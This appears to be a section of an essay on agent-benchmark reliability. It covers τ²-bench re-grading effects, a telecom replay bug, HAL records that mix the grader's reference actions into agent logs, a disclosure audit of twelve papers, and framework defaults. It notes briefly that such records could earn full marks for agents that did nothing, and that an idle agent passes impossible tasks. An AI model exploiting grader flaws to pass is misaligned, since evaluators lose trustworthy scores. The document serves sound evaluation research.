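Re-grading means applying a new version of a grader to stored runs, so maintainers can correct a rule without paying for new runs. τ²-bench provides a command for this. Liu re-graded public τ²-bench files with four versions of the software.

| Domain | What went into the new score | Warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code in release 1.0.1 | Changelog warned that scores were not comparable | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed |
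| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks in release 1.0.0 | Changelog listed the changes without such a warning | 77 of 800 verdicts changed |
| Telecom | A faulty check of how four files were recorded | Warnings about individual calls, but still a score | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking correction was handled well. According to the changelog, nearly all score changes were expected to be increases, and Liu found no pass that became a failure. The correction still changed the order of some of the 17 submissions, moving Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. If the new grader is right, the old grader's mistakes partly determined the earlier order.

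Re-grading changed almost one verdict in ten in the airline files. Some failures became passes and some passes became failures, so the changes partly cancelled out, and the models' scores fell by at most 7 points and rose by at most 2.5. This was still enough to reverse the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing a re-graded file with one that has its old scores means comparing results under two different rules.

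The telecom problem was a bug. In τ²-bench's solo mode, the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The re-grading command recognised this mode by a single agent name, but four files used a closely related name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools and all the recorded calls to them failed. Because release 1.0.1 had made the replay more lenient to keep old files working, the command still printed a score despite the failed calls. One agent's success rate fell from 99% to 17%. Another file, recorded under the expected name, kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

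According to Liu, τ²-bench's release 2.0.0 keeps results from versions 1.x and 2.0 on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning that they are not comparable. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't separate results from before and after the banking and airline changes, which both happened within the 1.x series. The maintainers still need to re-grade every entry on a tab, as they did for banking, or state which version produced each score. As of November 3, 2026, they had not merged a volunteer's fix for the faulty telecom check.

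### The grader's actions in the agent's record

HAL's problems with τ-bench also came from reused code. A mismatch between the two programs caused the grading bug that left about half of the Generalist scaffold's runs unscored, and a second mismatch damaged the records.

HAL's records list the grader's replay of the reference solution among the agent's own actions. This flaw helped Liu find the ungraded runs. Liu found these extra actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had called no tools, but the record still listed the entire reference solution.

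A grader that compared these records with the reference list of tool calls could give those 58 runs full marks. Anyone who counted tool calls would overestimate how much work the agents did, and a model trained on the records would be trained partly on the answer key.

Liu tested the records by replaying those for tasks whose reference solution has at least two actions before any final transfer to a human. Replaying the saved lists unchanged reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases. After Liu removed the grader's actions, the share rose to 92%.

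Cutting off the end of each list does not always remove the grader's actions, because when the Generalist transferred a customer to a human, it sent its closing message after the grading, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. HAL's maintainers now warn users about this on the leaderboard. Liu suggests recording who performed each action (the agent, the simulated user or the grader) and adding a file of known errors to the archive, so that anyone who downloads the data also gets the warning.

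### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Readers could account for inherited rules if papers described them. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how much papers describe, after failing to explain why two reports gave scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified.

Each paper was scored on five subjects: the exact benchmark and grader, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the reasons for failure. Each subject received 0, 0.5 or 1, and the paper's score was the average of the subjects that applied. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older language-model benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the software environment. AgentBench's table of how runs ended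 counted as a proper breakdown of failures.

The averages are only a rough guide. A single auditor scored every paper in one pass, so nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. The text of the OSWorld and MLE-bench papers failed to load properly, so the auditor relied on their abstracts and code repositories and may have counted details as missing that were in the papers.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave the original SWE-bench paper zero for its description of the agent scaffold, although the paper tested language models directly, without one. They accept that another auditor might have marked this subject as not applicable. That change alone would raise the paper's score by a quarter if the other four subjects all apply. The audit's questions may also explain part of the gap between agent benchmarks and older ones, since there is less to disclose about a test without a scaffold.

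The finding about environments is more solid because it concerns a specific detail. The auditor looked for a digest, a fingerprint calculated from a software package's contents that changes if the package does. Several papers instead gave a tag, a name that maintainers can later attach to a different package. Someone who uses the same tag a year later may unknowingly run different software.

### Shared defaults or rules for each task

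The main advantage of shared defaults is comparable scores. If each benchmark treats crashes differently, an agent's higher score on one could reflect either greater skill at that kind of work or a more lenient rule. A common framework also makes large studies practical. Shi and colleagues used Harbor to compare 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 6,627 tasks, and they estimate that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold.

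However, a rule that suits one task can be wrong for another. Partial credit, for example, may suit a game but not a refund. Using the same scaffold for every model also affects the results. Terminus-2, which Shi and colleagues' study used for every model, can only issue terminal commands and has no built-in tools for images or web pages. On the same Harbor-Index tasks, 42% of its runs timed out, compared with 26% in the other scaffolds.

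Shared failure labels are hard to apply consistently. Shi and colleagues applied 12 labels to failed runs from 45 benchmarks. Two people labeling a sample reached a kappa of 0.66, which is moderate agreement, but six of the labels fell below 0.5 and appear only as "others" in the main chart. Software can record how a run ended, so a shared list of endings avoids this problem.

I think frameworks should record the ending, the final state and the grader's verdict in the same form for every benchmark, but let each task's designers decide how to score each ending. A designer could give no credit for a refund made late and partial credit for a game score reached late, and other researchers could still apply one common rule to all the stored runs. The framework should print the designer's rule next to the score and should not run until someone has chosen a rule. This is slightly more work for designers,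 but it prevents a default from accidentally becoming a scoring rule.

### Comparing the proposed remedies

Liu wants every score reported with the versions of the grader and task data that produced it. *Benchmarks as Software* similarly proposes numbered releases with a digest for each task and a public record of changes. Readers could then tell when two airline scores came from different criteria. Pinning versions would not have revealed the telecom bug, because the version number was correct and the software misread the files. Mistakes in a pinned grader also remain until someone releases a new version.

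A published re-grade difference lists the verdicts that changed between versions. It would have exposed the telecom bug at once, because scores fell by at least 59 points. Liu also suggests stopping the re-grade with an error if too many replayed tool calls return something different from the original run. A volunteer has proposed this check as an option for τ²-bench. Re-grading needs stored runs, however, and can't reveal a flaw that both versions share. For example, an agent that does nothing would pass the same impossible airline requests under both versions, so the list of differences would be empty.

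A disclosure schema, such as the five subjects in the twelve-paper audit, is the easiest remedy to apply widely because it works for papers that release no records and takes an auditor about an hour per paper. But it measures whether a paper describes its evaluation, not whether the evaluation worked. HAL released its code and records, and would probably have scored well on several of the five subjects even though half of the Generalist's runs went ungraded. The schema covers counts of environment errors and grader timeouts, but not whether those runs stayed in the denominator.

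A leaderboard that keeps its runs should prioritize reporting versions and re-grade differences, because these can help catch errors as well as describe them. Re-grading τ²-bench's stored runs required no new agent runs, so it cost little compared with the original evaluation. A paper without stored runs can't report re-grade differences, but it can name its grader's version and state how it handled every crashed run.
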